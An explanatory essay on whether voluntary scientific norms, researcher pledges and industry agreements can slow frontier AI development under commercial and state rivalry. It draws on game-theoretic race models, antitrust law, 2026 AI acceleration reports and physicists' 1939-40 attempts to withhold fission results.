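# Can voluntary scientific norms restrain AI development under competitive and commercial pressure?

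## Scientific norms and the pressures against them

Scientists have sometimes agreed not to do research they thought dangerous, or not to publish its results, even though no law required this. In the best-known case, in 1974, molecular biologists postponed certain experiments on recombinant DNA until they could meet and agree on precautions. In 2026 it became a practical question whether such voluntary restraint could also slow artificial intelligence, where companies compete for very large sums and governments see a strategic race.

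*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models of their time. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research. In September Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, one of those companies, made a similar appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Development still continued, and in November OpenAI released another frontier model, presented in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The July signatories had already explained why, writing that "intense competitive pressure" discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

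### What counts as a scientific norm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as a group's rules about what its members may, must and must not do, enforced through social sanctions and pressure. These rules can be unwritten. A scientific norm is a shared expectation among researchers about what work they should do or publish. It is upheld through reputation and by journals, funders and employers, not by courts.

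A law, by contrast, binds people who never agreed to it, and the state punishes those who break it. A treaty binds governments, which may trust each other so little that they need inspections. For that reason, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues make verification a key part of their proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt dangerous advances in AI.

A company's own policy binds only that company, and only for as long as its management chooses. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Amodei explains in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). That decision did not commit its competitors to do the same. A commercial agreement among competing companies to limit what they build or how fast they build it looks more like a norm, but the parties are firms and the agreement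 may be unlawful. Amodei expects some useful forms of coordination among AI companies to need government support because of legal obstacles.

A moratorium is an agreed halt to a defined kind of research, usually until stated conditions are met. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, distinguishes it from a ban, which people presume to be permanent. He also sorts moratoria by whether a legislature, another part of government, or the scientific community imposes them. Only a moratorium that scientists impose on themselves is a scientific norm.

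Much of this research is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, so restraint usually means giving up some of the benefit along with the harm. Vermeer uses the term more narrowly, for technologies with both peaceful and military applications, and therefore classes the genetic engineering of the 1970s as not dual-use, although it was in the wider sense.

### How a norm restrains people

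First, researchers have to agree that some line of work is dangerous, or too dangerous for now. They agree more easily about a narrow technical hazard than about an ethical question. Vermeer attributes the success of the 1970s moratorium partly to a small community arguing about tractable safety risks. Agreement was much harder to reach in the later debate on editing human embryos, which involved ethics, more parties and more money.

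Next they need a rule that people can tell has been broken, such as "Do not put these genes into this bacterium." "Do not go too fast" is a poor rule because two honest researchers can disagree about whether anyone has broken it.

Someone must then be able to notice a violation, and the violator must face some consequence. Peers can withhold esteem and collaboration. Gatekeepers, meaning bodies whose consent the work needs, such as funders, journals, universities, suppliers and employers, have much more power. A funder can stop an experiment by withdrawing a grant, even if the researcher does not care what colleagues think.

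The norm of disclosing AI use in science shows what happens when violations are neither detected nor penalized. Since 2023, every major scientific publisher has required authors to disclose their use of generative AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reports disclosure rates of one to two percent in the fields with data, despite widespread use. Editors cannot readily tell assisted text from unassisted text, so authors risk little by not disclosing. Authors who comply face a penalty, because evaluators rate a manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they learn that AI helped.

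Castellacci and colleagues compare this with the advance registration of clinical trials. Researchers at first resisted registration because they saw it as an admission that they could not be trusted. Over roughly a decade it became a mark of quality, largely because leading journals began to require and display it.

Community biology laboratories, where people do biotechnology outside universities and companies, seem to have better means of enforcing norms. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, found that many of these laboratories require members to accept a code of ethics. Some also interview applicants, or have people work in pairs or groups. These practices let laboratories screen members and let members notice what others are doing. Sundaram relied on the laboratories' own rules and interviews with members, which establish that the safeguards exist but provide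 less evidence of how well they would work against a determined violator.

Norms also depend on what people expect of one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, people conform to a norm when they prefer to do so if others do, and believe that others will. Both that belief and its loss can be self-reinforcing. A few visible violations that go unpunished may dissolve a norm even though nobody has changed their mind about the danger.

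### Priority, money and state rivalry

Defection means breaking or staying out of a restraint in order to gain from others keeping it. What the defector stands to gain determines who can take that gain away.

The oldest incentive to break a scientific norm is priority, the credit for being first. A biologist who observes a moratorium may lose that credit to a rival. But the scientific community awards the credit itself, so the rival gains little if journals refuse the paper and colleagues treat the result as a disgrace.

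Commercial gain comes from customers and investors, whom journal editors do not control. Martin (2026), in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars when their chief executives called for a slowdown, and that AI stocks fell that week. Commercial pressure does not always prevail, however, as OpenAI's chief executive said that safety concerns would delay its listing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also reward caution. In this account, recruits who choose Anthropic for a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take an interest in the practice. Amodei is describing his own firm as its chief executive, and the argument concerns practices that rivals can copy with little sacrifice, so it may not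 apply to giving up months of progress.

The history of encryption shows how commerce can erode an agreement that had been working. In the 1970s, academics invented public-key cryptography, which made strong encryption practical for ordinary users. The US National Security Agency feared losing its ability to read foreign communications. It tried and failed to have the research defunded, then tried to use arms-export rules against it. In 1979 it began talks with the universities instead. According to Vermeer, the result was a consensus that some national-security review of cryptography research was legitimate, within limits.

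Over the next two decades, banks, health care and online commerce came to need strong encryption, and there is some evidence that American software firms lost sales to foreign competitors that faced no such restrictions. The consensus largely disappeared, and most of the export controls were gone a few years after a critical National Academies report in 1996. Besides commercial pressure, Vermeer blames officials for failing to keep the private sector involved in their decisions.

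Rivalry between states puts even more pressure on a norm. Research that a government funds or directs for military or strategic ends can be kept secret from foreign peers and can do without journals and outside funders. Rivalry between states also gives private researchers a reason to keep going. Amodei calls a pause in AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies from each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. His argument may well be right, but it supports a course that companies would have a commercial interest in following anyway, so it is difficult to tell from outside which of the two motivates them.

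### Mutual restraint as a two-player game

Martin sees the AI companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two laboratories must each decide whether to hold back from a dangerous line of research or pursue it. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better.

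| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A goes ahead** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Laboratories A and B both prefer mutual restraint, which gives them 3 each, to a race, which gives them 2 each. If B holds back, A gets 4 by going ahead and 3 by holding back. If B goes ahead, A gets 2 by going ahead and 0 by holding back. Going ahead is therefore better for A whatever B does. The same reasoning applies to B, so both go ahead and get 2 each. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the 4 is the temptation payoff and the 0 is the sucker's payoff.

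If a laboratory caught going ahead also loses 6 points, the expected penalty for going ahead is 6 multiplied by the chance of detection.

- With a 10 percent chance of detection the expected cost is 0.6. A lone defector still expects 3.4, which beats 3, and nothing changes.
- With a 25 percent chance the expected cost is 1.5. A lone defector now expects 2.5, so holding back pays as long as the other laboratory holds back. If the other goes ahead, though, joining the race is still worth 0.5 against nothing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one the laboratories end up with depends on what each expects of the other.
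- With a 50 percent chance the expected cost is 3, and holding back is the better choice whatever the other side does.

The 50 percent case assumes that someone will punish a laboratory for breaking the rule even when everyone else is breaking it too. Peers who have broken the rule themselves are unlikely to do so. Peer pressure alone therefore tends to leave a norm in the middle case, where it survives only while laboratories trust each other to comply. A stronger norm needs a gatekeeper or a government that is not in the race.

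The size of the payoff matters as much as the chance of detection. If the payoff for going ahead alone rises from 4 to 40, a defector who is certain to receive the 6-point penalty still gets 34. The penalty would have to exceed 37 to change the decision. The harm from a bad reputation among colleagues does not grow in proportion to a company's market value, and this is the basic reason to doubt that a norm that held among professors will hold among companies.

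Detection can help even without a penalty, if the laboratories face the same choice every year. Suppose the payoffs in the table recur annually for ten years, and B holds back until it notices that A has gone ahead, then goes ahead as well. Keeping the agreement earns A 30 points. Cheating earns A 4 points for every year that it goes unnoticed and 2 for every year after that, so A gains by cheating only if it can hide it for more than five years.

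This works because B can catch up. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of building its more capable successors, might turn a short lead into a lasting one. B would then learn of the breach too late to respond.

The table also applies only if both sides prefer mutual restraint to a race. A laboratory that thinks the danger is imaginary, or that winning is worth any risk, will want to go ahead whatever assurances it gets about its rival. These preferences can change with the evidence, however. Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time, but he thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable now.

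### Delay, safer methods and lasting abstention

Some restraints only postpone the work. How much a delay helps depends on how people use the time, and delay also has drawbacks. Vermeer judges that the encryption controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users, possibly the ones who worried officials most, obtained it anyway. The controls also slowed adoption inside the United States and left American systems less secure.

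Other restraints last until researchers have found a safer way to proceed. The recombinant DNA moratorium was meant to be temporary, and it ended with guidelines that matched laboratory precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Lasting abstention is much harder, because people must leave the work undone even though they know how to do it and somebody would profit, and the norm must outlast its founders.

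These outcomes should be judged separately, because a halt of a year or so may succeed completely as a search for safer methods and fail completely as abstention. The 2026 proposals for AI mostly ask for time and better safeguards. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities, and says explicitly that this does not mean halting training. That goal is more modest than abstention, and short scientific pauses are a fair precedent for it, but it is also harder to police. An outsider can in principle establish whether a laboratory has stopped, but establishing that it has slowed down requires knowing how fast it would otherwise have gone.

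Seven questions help to show, for any particular restraint, what held it up and what brought it down:

1. Who agreed to it, and who with the ability to do the work stayed out?
2. What did they give up? Forgoing an experiment that nobody much wanted to run proves little.
3. Who could enforce it, and did the work really need that body's consent?
4. What pulled against it: priority, money, state rivalry, or some mixture?
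5. What did governments do? They may back a norm with law, leave it alone, or secretly pay for the forbidden work.
6. How long did it hold?
7. What ended it? A planned expiry, a safer method, a defector and a change of mind about the danger are very different endings.

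## Why researchers might agree where companies cannot

Restraint is easier to agree on when there is little to bargain over. A company that slows down gives up revenue and has to trust its competitors not to take it. The researchers who work there may have less to lose, and may already share a view of the danger with researchers at competing companies. If so, a norm among researchers could hold AI back even while their employers went on competing. The argument has four premises:

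1. AI researchers have similar training and see much of the same evidence, whichever company or country they work in, so they can reach the same conclusion about a danger.
2. They care about more than their company's profits, and unlike its directors they have no duty to its shareholders.
3. They can change employers, so a company that ignores their views may lose them.
4. They need to agree only that some line of work is too dangerous. Companies must also settle who gains and who loses from a slowdown, and must trust each other to keep to it.

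In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace thinks that many AI researchers already see a serious existential risk in AI, so someone who presses for caution is cooperating with them. She also doubts that national borders divide researchers very much. She had written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia. Perhaps a hundred replied, and corresponding with them felt much like dealing with people in the United States. That is only an impression, and people who answer a stranger's email are probably the easiest to talk to.

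Grace also argues that people can coordinate without making any agreement. Almost nobody eats sand, because people know it would be bad for them. If some kind of AI would probably kill its own makers, accurate information might be enough to stop them from building it. Social pressure can work on people who are unconvinced, just as many people who admire Victorian clothes don't wear them in the street because nobody else does.

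Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, support the premise about motives in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They point out that companies consist of people who care how their products affect others, and they expect motives other than profit to favor responsible development almost always. But they offer this as a reason for hope about companies, not as a reason to look for agreement elsewhere.

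The best evidence on researchers' mobility comes from Amodei, who describes recruits telling the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says this works "almost without fail". He adds that the effect is stronger when the careful company is also the leading one, but admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Recruits also need a more careful company to join, and if every frontier company is racing, a researcher who objects can only leave the frontier.

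### What companies have to settle

Askell and colleagues describe responsible AI development as a collective action problem, of which the prisoner's dilemma is the simplest case. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, when they all gain a lot if everyone is careful, and when they all lose a lot if no one is. It also helps if a company that cooperates alone loses little and a company that cheats gains little.

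Frontier AI does badly on those last two conditions if being first is worth a great deal. Askell and colleagues are cautious about assuming that it is, since late entrants to a market can copy the leader's research and often do better. But even companies that agree about the danger would have to decide when a slowdown starts and who keeps a lead while it lasts. The leading company would want to freeze everyone's position, while the others would want time to catch up first. Researchers who only want to say that a certain experiment is too dangerous don't have to settle these questions.

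In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) formally model the competition as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

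A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all have chosen the same s. One team considers cutting its safety by a small amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, so it loses ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at

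s = μ / (e × n)

The chance of disaster is 1 minus the safety level the teams choose. If μ is at least e × n, every team takes full precautions. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and run a 50 percent risk of disaster, while five teams choose 0.2 and run an 80 percent risk.

The model has another version in which every team knows every capability. The most capable team then always wins, and it takes only as many precautions as its lead allows: its safety level is the size of the lead divided by e. With μ at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

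| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities unknown, e = 1** | 50% | 80% |
| **Capabilities unknown, e = 0.5** | 0% | 60% |
| **Capabilities public, e = 1** | 67% | 83% |
| **Capabilities public, e = 0.5** | 42% | 67% |

In these terms, the case for relying on researchers is largely that their e is lower than their employers'. When a rival wins, a company may lose its market, but its researchers can apply for jobs with the winner. If researchers chose the safety level, the danger would fall, though with five teams it would still be large.

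Mobility also has drawbacks. Researchers who move between companies bring some knowledge of how far along their old employer was, which pushes the race toward the more dangerous situation in which everyone knows who is ahead. They also bring techniques, which shortens the lead that a careful company could use to work on safety.

### When the danger changes the incentives

The teams in that model have to build, but Grace considers games in which players can abstain. In an ordinary arms race, a player loses 1 unit by building weapons, and a player with more weapons than the other takes 10 units from it. Building is better whatever the other player does, as in the two-laboratory prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that everything is destroyed and each player loses 10. Each player then does best by doing whatever the other does. If the other builds,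 the expected payoff is −6 for building and −10 for abstaining. If the other abstains, it is −1 for building and 0 for abstaining.

With these numbers, even if the other side abstains, abstaining makes sense only when the chance of destruction is above 45 percent. But Grace made the numbers up, and human extinction is surely much worse than losing an arms race. If destruction counts as a loss of 100 instead of 10, the threshold falls to about 8 percent. In the survey Grace cites, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 5 to 10 percent. In a game like this one, fairly small differences of opinion about the danger could decide whether restraint is possible.

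The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, imagines two countries that could build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds it first, 60 percent if the other does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the other country is rushing, you have a reason to rush too, since you lower the risk and may win. If the other country is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent, and winning may not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. The risk of extinction still won't restrain a country that doesn't believe it is real.

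Researchers could therefore make a difference without refusing to work. If they convinced the executives of every frontier company that the danger was real, the companies would see more reason to hold back, and restraint would need less enforcement. Grace guessed in 2022 that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown, but admitted to having little evidence. Some of those leaders have since called for slower development, but their companies have kept going. Either these leaders think the danger is too small to make holding back worthwhile, or they expect someone else to rush.

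### Promises with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines when promises between competitors would work. In its model, two teams develop AI in steps, competing for a large prize. A team can skip safety precautions to save money and move faster, but it may then suffer a disaster and lose everything it has won. Over time, teams copy whichever strategies do best.

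If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the chance of disaster. Below 33 percent, the teams are better off taking the risk. Above 78 percent, recklessness does so badly that careful behavior spreads on its own. Between 33 and 78 percent, the teams would be better off if they were all careful, but recklessness spreads instead, so only this range needs outside intervention.

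In Han and colleagues' model, teams can promise to be careful before they start, but the promise counts only if both teams make it. A team that refuses can take risks without punishment, but so can the other team, so neither has to be careful while its rival openly races. If a team breaks its promise, the other team or an outside institution can slow it down.

These promises lead to mostly careful behavior in the middle range, provided that punishment slows the cheat a lot and the punisher only a little. In the favorable case, a team gives up 0.3 units of speed to cut the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a careful team. When punishment slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some teams that promise and then cheat survive.

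Cutting a competitor's speed by two thirds is a severe penalty, and it is hard to see how one AI company could lawfully impose it on another. Researchers might come closer by leaving a company that had broken its promise. Someone would also have to notice the breach, whereas detection is automatic in the model. Another simplification is that a disaster harms only the reckless team. If the public would suffer too, restraint is worthwhile at risks far below 33 percent, where the teams themselves would see no reason for it.

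### Antitrust law

Companies that exchanged such promises would also risk violating antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide on its own to slow down, but an agreement among competitors to delay their products is riskier because it resembles an agreement to limit output, which courts usually condemn without considering the motives behind it.

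Calling the agreement a professional code of ethics would not solve this. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an engineers' code that prohibited competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead engineers to do cheap and careless work, endangering the public. The Court rejected this defense, holding that judges must ask how an agreement affects competition and that the policy of the statute "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad".

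AI companies would be making much the same argument about speed that the engineers made about price. But the Court left some room for ethical rules that regulate and promote competition in a profession, so common safety tests or a shared system for reporting incidents would probably have a better chance in court than an agreement on when to train or release a model.

*Coordinated Pausing*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out four ways in which developers might pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. In the first, each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they use the same auditor and all pause if any model fails its tests. In the fourth, the law requires them to test and pause. The antitrust risk is probably greatest when developers agree among themselves,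 with or without a shared auditor, and smallest when the law requires them to pause. American law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for such a law, even one that would limit competition, so a joint appeal to Congress is much safer for them than a private agreement.

American antitrust law largely exempts workers who act together in a labor dispute. The exemption is mainly for disputes over matters such as pay and conditions, and it is uncertain whether it would cover a walk-out across several companies to slow down a technology. Still, researchers have a better claim to it than their companies do. Workers can lose the exemption by teaming up with employers, so it would be risky to let a sympathetic chief executive organize the walk-out.

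### From agreeing to acting

Researchers who agree about a danger may still wait for each other to act. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this difficulty in 1978 by giving each member of a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose 100 researchers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The researcher with a threshold of 0 walks out first, which prompts the one with a threshold of 1 to follow, then the one with a threshold of 2, until all 100 have left.

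If a single threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first researcher walks out and nobody follows. Yet this group has almost exactly the same opinions as the one in which everybody walks out. Even an accurate survey of how worried researchers are may therefore be a poor guide to what they will do.

A conditional pledge can get around the gap because people sign it before anyone has to act. Suppose the second group has a pledge that takes effect at 50 signatures. Fifty of its members have thresholds of 49 or lower, so each is willing to leave with 49 others. They all sign and leave together, and the rest then follow one by one.

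In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a pledge of this kind. Signatories would promise to stop working on more capable models for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier company signed too. The proposal left both numbers open. Signatories could take leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would publish anonymous totals for each company and keep the names secret until the pledge took effect. The provisional list of companies was OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

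Requiring signatures from every company reassures people that their competitors will stop too, but it also gives the least willing workforce a veto. If each of the seven companies independently had an 80 percent chance of reaching N, the chance of all seven reaching it would be only 21 percent. The chances would not be independent, since people at one company could see the totals rising at others. But 80 percent seems very generous for companies in China, where the author expects employees to face closer government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing a job.

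Employees in the United States also face considerable personal risks. Those who walk out may be fired, and those on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The author also knows of no entirely safe way to confirm that a signatory works at a frontier company without the employer finding out. The proposal therefore begins with a survey asking employees whether they would accept any version of the pledge. The author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted to take it up.

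In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman was back within days. This is the only collective threat on this scale that employees of a frontier AI company have made, and it shows that researchers and their colleagues can organize quickly and make a company give way by threatening to leave. But employees who walked out to slow AI down could not expect the benefits these employees had, because Microsoft had promised them jobs and the threat helped to protect the value of their shares.

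### How far researchers agree

Most surveys cover the whole field of AI research, but a walk-out would depend on a few thousand people at a handful of companies. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the largest international survey of AI researchers up to that point. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team concluded that existential danger was not the main worry for most of them.

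Researchers give different answers when asked directly about extreme outcomes. In 2023 AI Impacts, the group where Grace works, asked 2,778 researchers for the probability that humans would lose control of advanced AI, leading to extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. According to the pledge proposal, many top researchers thought the chance was not negligible. More were worried about less extreme harms, with 86 percent substantially or extremely concerned about disinformation made with AI and 73 percent about AI-enabled biological weapons.

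These results are compatible, since someone may put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still name disinformation as their greatest worry. An open question shows what is on researchers' minds, and a direct one can draw out a view they would not have volunteered. Neither kind of question establishes that researchers agree on what to stop doing, which a norm requires.

A survey question about speed comes a little closer. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten AI researchers surveyed opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 percent favored it. That is well short of a consensus, and a researcher can oppose maximum speed without wanting to delay any particular experiment. The survey also dates from early 2025, before much of the progress that has since changed people's minds.

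The company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 are better evidence about the people whose work matters most, but signing a request to the government is a much smaller sacrifice than walking out.

A norm can bind even people who do not share the reasons for it. Grace's example is political correctness, where people who enforce the norm can also punish those who fail to enforce it, so a small core of believers may be enough. But this kind of pressure works poorly on skeptical researchers whose employers and immediate colleagues all approve of their work, because they have little to fear from the disapproval of people elsewhere.

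### Equity, replacement and automation

Although researchers have no duty to shareholders, many at frontier companies own shares themselves. This gives them a direct stake in their own company winning, which raises the e in the race model that mobility was supposed to lower. It may also make them reluctant to leave before they can sell. Some will give up the money anyway, and those who have already sold enough shares to live on can afford to. Still, staff stand to lose more money by slowing their company down as it gets closer to a very large stock-market listing.

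Companies can also replace people who leave. The most worried researchers would leave first, and their replacements would probably worry less. One objection on Grace's list is that safety-minded people can push for better choices inside a company, and a walk-out would remove that influence when it was needed. Grace thinks people often overrate the value of having someone with their own values in the room, but would still give up a lot to be there.

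A further objection, from a reader of the pledge proposal, was that losing researchers may not slow progress much if it depends mainly on computing power and data. The reader also estimated that the less trustworthy companies were only two to five months behind the leader, and concluded that a year-long pause would fail without people from xAI. The proposal's author replied that companies still needed their researchers, but agreed that researchers might be running out of time to have a major impact.

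The best evidence on that last point comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and studies their risks. Its team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed some 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmark analysis. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

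The Decoder reports that Claude now writes more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code. In a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that one new model, Mythos Preview, had quadrupled their output, although Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower.

These numbers describe people working with AI, so they don't show that researchers have already lost their leverage. If a researcher gets twice as much done with AI's help, the company loses twice as much work when that researcher leaves. A three-month walk-out also sets the company back as far as a six-month one would have at the old pace. Researchers' leverage falls once AI can carry on without them, or once the few who stay can direct it well enough to cover for those who left.

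That may happen soon. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and nearly fully automates it by the end of that year. The extrapolation extends a short trend a long way, but if it is roughly right, a pledge that took a year to collect signatures could come into force when companies needed little of the signatories' work. The signatories would still know what their companies were doing, and could tell evaluators, legislators and the public, as the employees who spoke to METR did.

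## Physicists and nuclear weapons, 1939 to 1950

Researchers can withhold their results or their labor, and nuclear physicists tried both. In 1939 and 1940, some of them tried to keep discoveries about nuclear chain reactions out of print. In 1949 and 1950, several of the same people opposed the hydrogen bomb, and some refused to work on it. Both times, the pressure came from scientific rivals and from governments that were at war or feared one, and little private money was at stake.

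### Szilard's appeal for silence

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, began thinking about a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron striking an atom released two more neutrons, those could strike two more atoms, and the energy released might grow explosively. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes Szilard's early attempts to control the idea. He patented it and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

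In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, which physicists soon called fission. Physicists then needed to find out whether each fission released enough neutrons to keep a chain reaction going. Szilard, by then in New York, wanted to keep the answer from Germany. He approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who responded "Nuts!" Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that Fermi considered a chain reaction only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent. Fermi's colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 percent was not remote if it meant that they might die of it.

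On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group seemed likely to make the same measurement. He said that physicists in New York might propose to stop publishing, and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his work on fission but not secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and the Paris group assumed Szilard had dropped the idea.

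By the middle of March both groups had found that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi not to publish. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted the majority's view and arranged to ask the journal to delay publication.

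Almost at once they learned that the Paris group had published the same finding in *Nature*. Fermi concluded there was nothing left to hide. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would show how likely a chain reaction was. He also thought the Americans could withhold their own results to persuade the French to do the same, since the French would otherwise be sharing results and getting none from the Americans in return.

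Szilard and his friends tried to enlist every laboratory outside the dictatorships. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, cabled a plan to a friend in the Paris group. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. The prominent British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised their support. Niels Bohr joined, although he doubted that secrecy would work. A competing group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and the organizers brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who saw nearly every important American physics paper.

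Joliot-Curie refused in early April. Drawing on the group's later recollections, Weart gives several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open international science. He and his colleagues expected nuclear power long before any bomb, and feared they would struggle to raise money for it if others published first. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact whose only visible backers were two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Even if everyone kept to it, they thought, copies passing between four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union. An American press report had also wrongly credited the Washington group with the same discovery several weeks earlier, so the secret seemed to be out.

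Most of these reasons concern what other people would do. In the two-laboratory game described earlier, a player who expects the other to go ahead does best by going ahead too, and Fermi's letter had given the French good reason to expect that others would. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

On April 7 the Paris group sent *Nature* its estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but when the paper appeared on April 22, it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists wrote to their Academy of Sciences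 about uranium around the same time, though it is less certain that the French paper prompted them.

Columbia also published. George Pegram, the head of physics there, made the decision, partly on a false premise, according to Szilard's recollections. Rabi had learned that a physicist in Illinois knew the results and concluded that they were no longer secret, but Szilard had told the man in confidence.

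The experiment was difficult, and only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing it at the time, so withholding the results might have delayed the German and British programs by some months. It could hardly have prevented them, because the discovery of fission was public and German physicists already understood why a chain reaction mattered.

### How secrecy worked in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but physicists in the neutral United States kept publishing. American industry took little interest. Szilard asked the Union Carbon and Carbide Company to lend him about $2,000 worth of graphite for an experiment. Its research director doubted he could gamble with the stockholders' money, and the company would only sell him the graphite.

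Szilard could at least withhold his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a reactor from uranium and graphite, and asked the editor not to print it yet. He also used the paper to bargain with the government. Albert Einstein wrote a letter, which an intermediary forwarded to President Roosevelt, warning that the paper would be published unless someone held it up. The letter led to another meeting of the government's uranium committee, but the committee left secrecy to the scientists. An admiral who attended suggested that they censor themselves as they thought necessary.

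Szilard recognized that giving up publication would hurt some physicists more than others. He told the committee that those who had not yet established a reputation should be compensated for it, and suggested extra pay.

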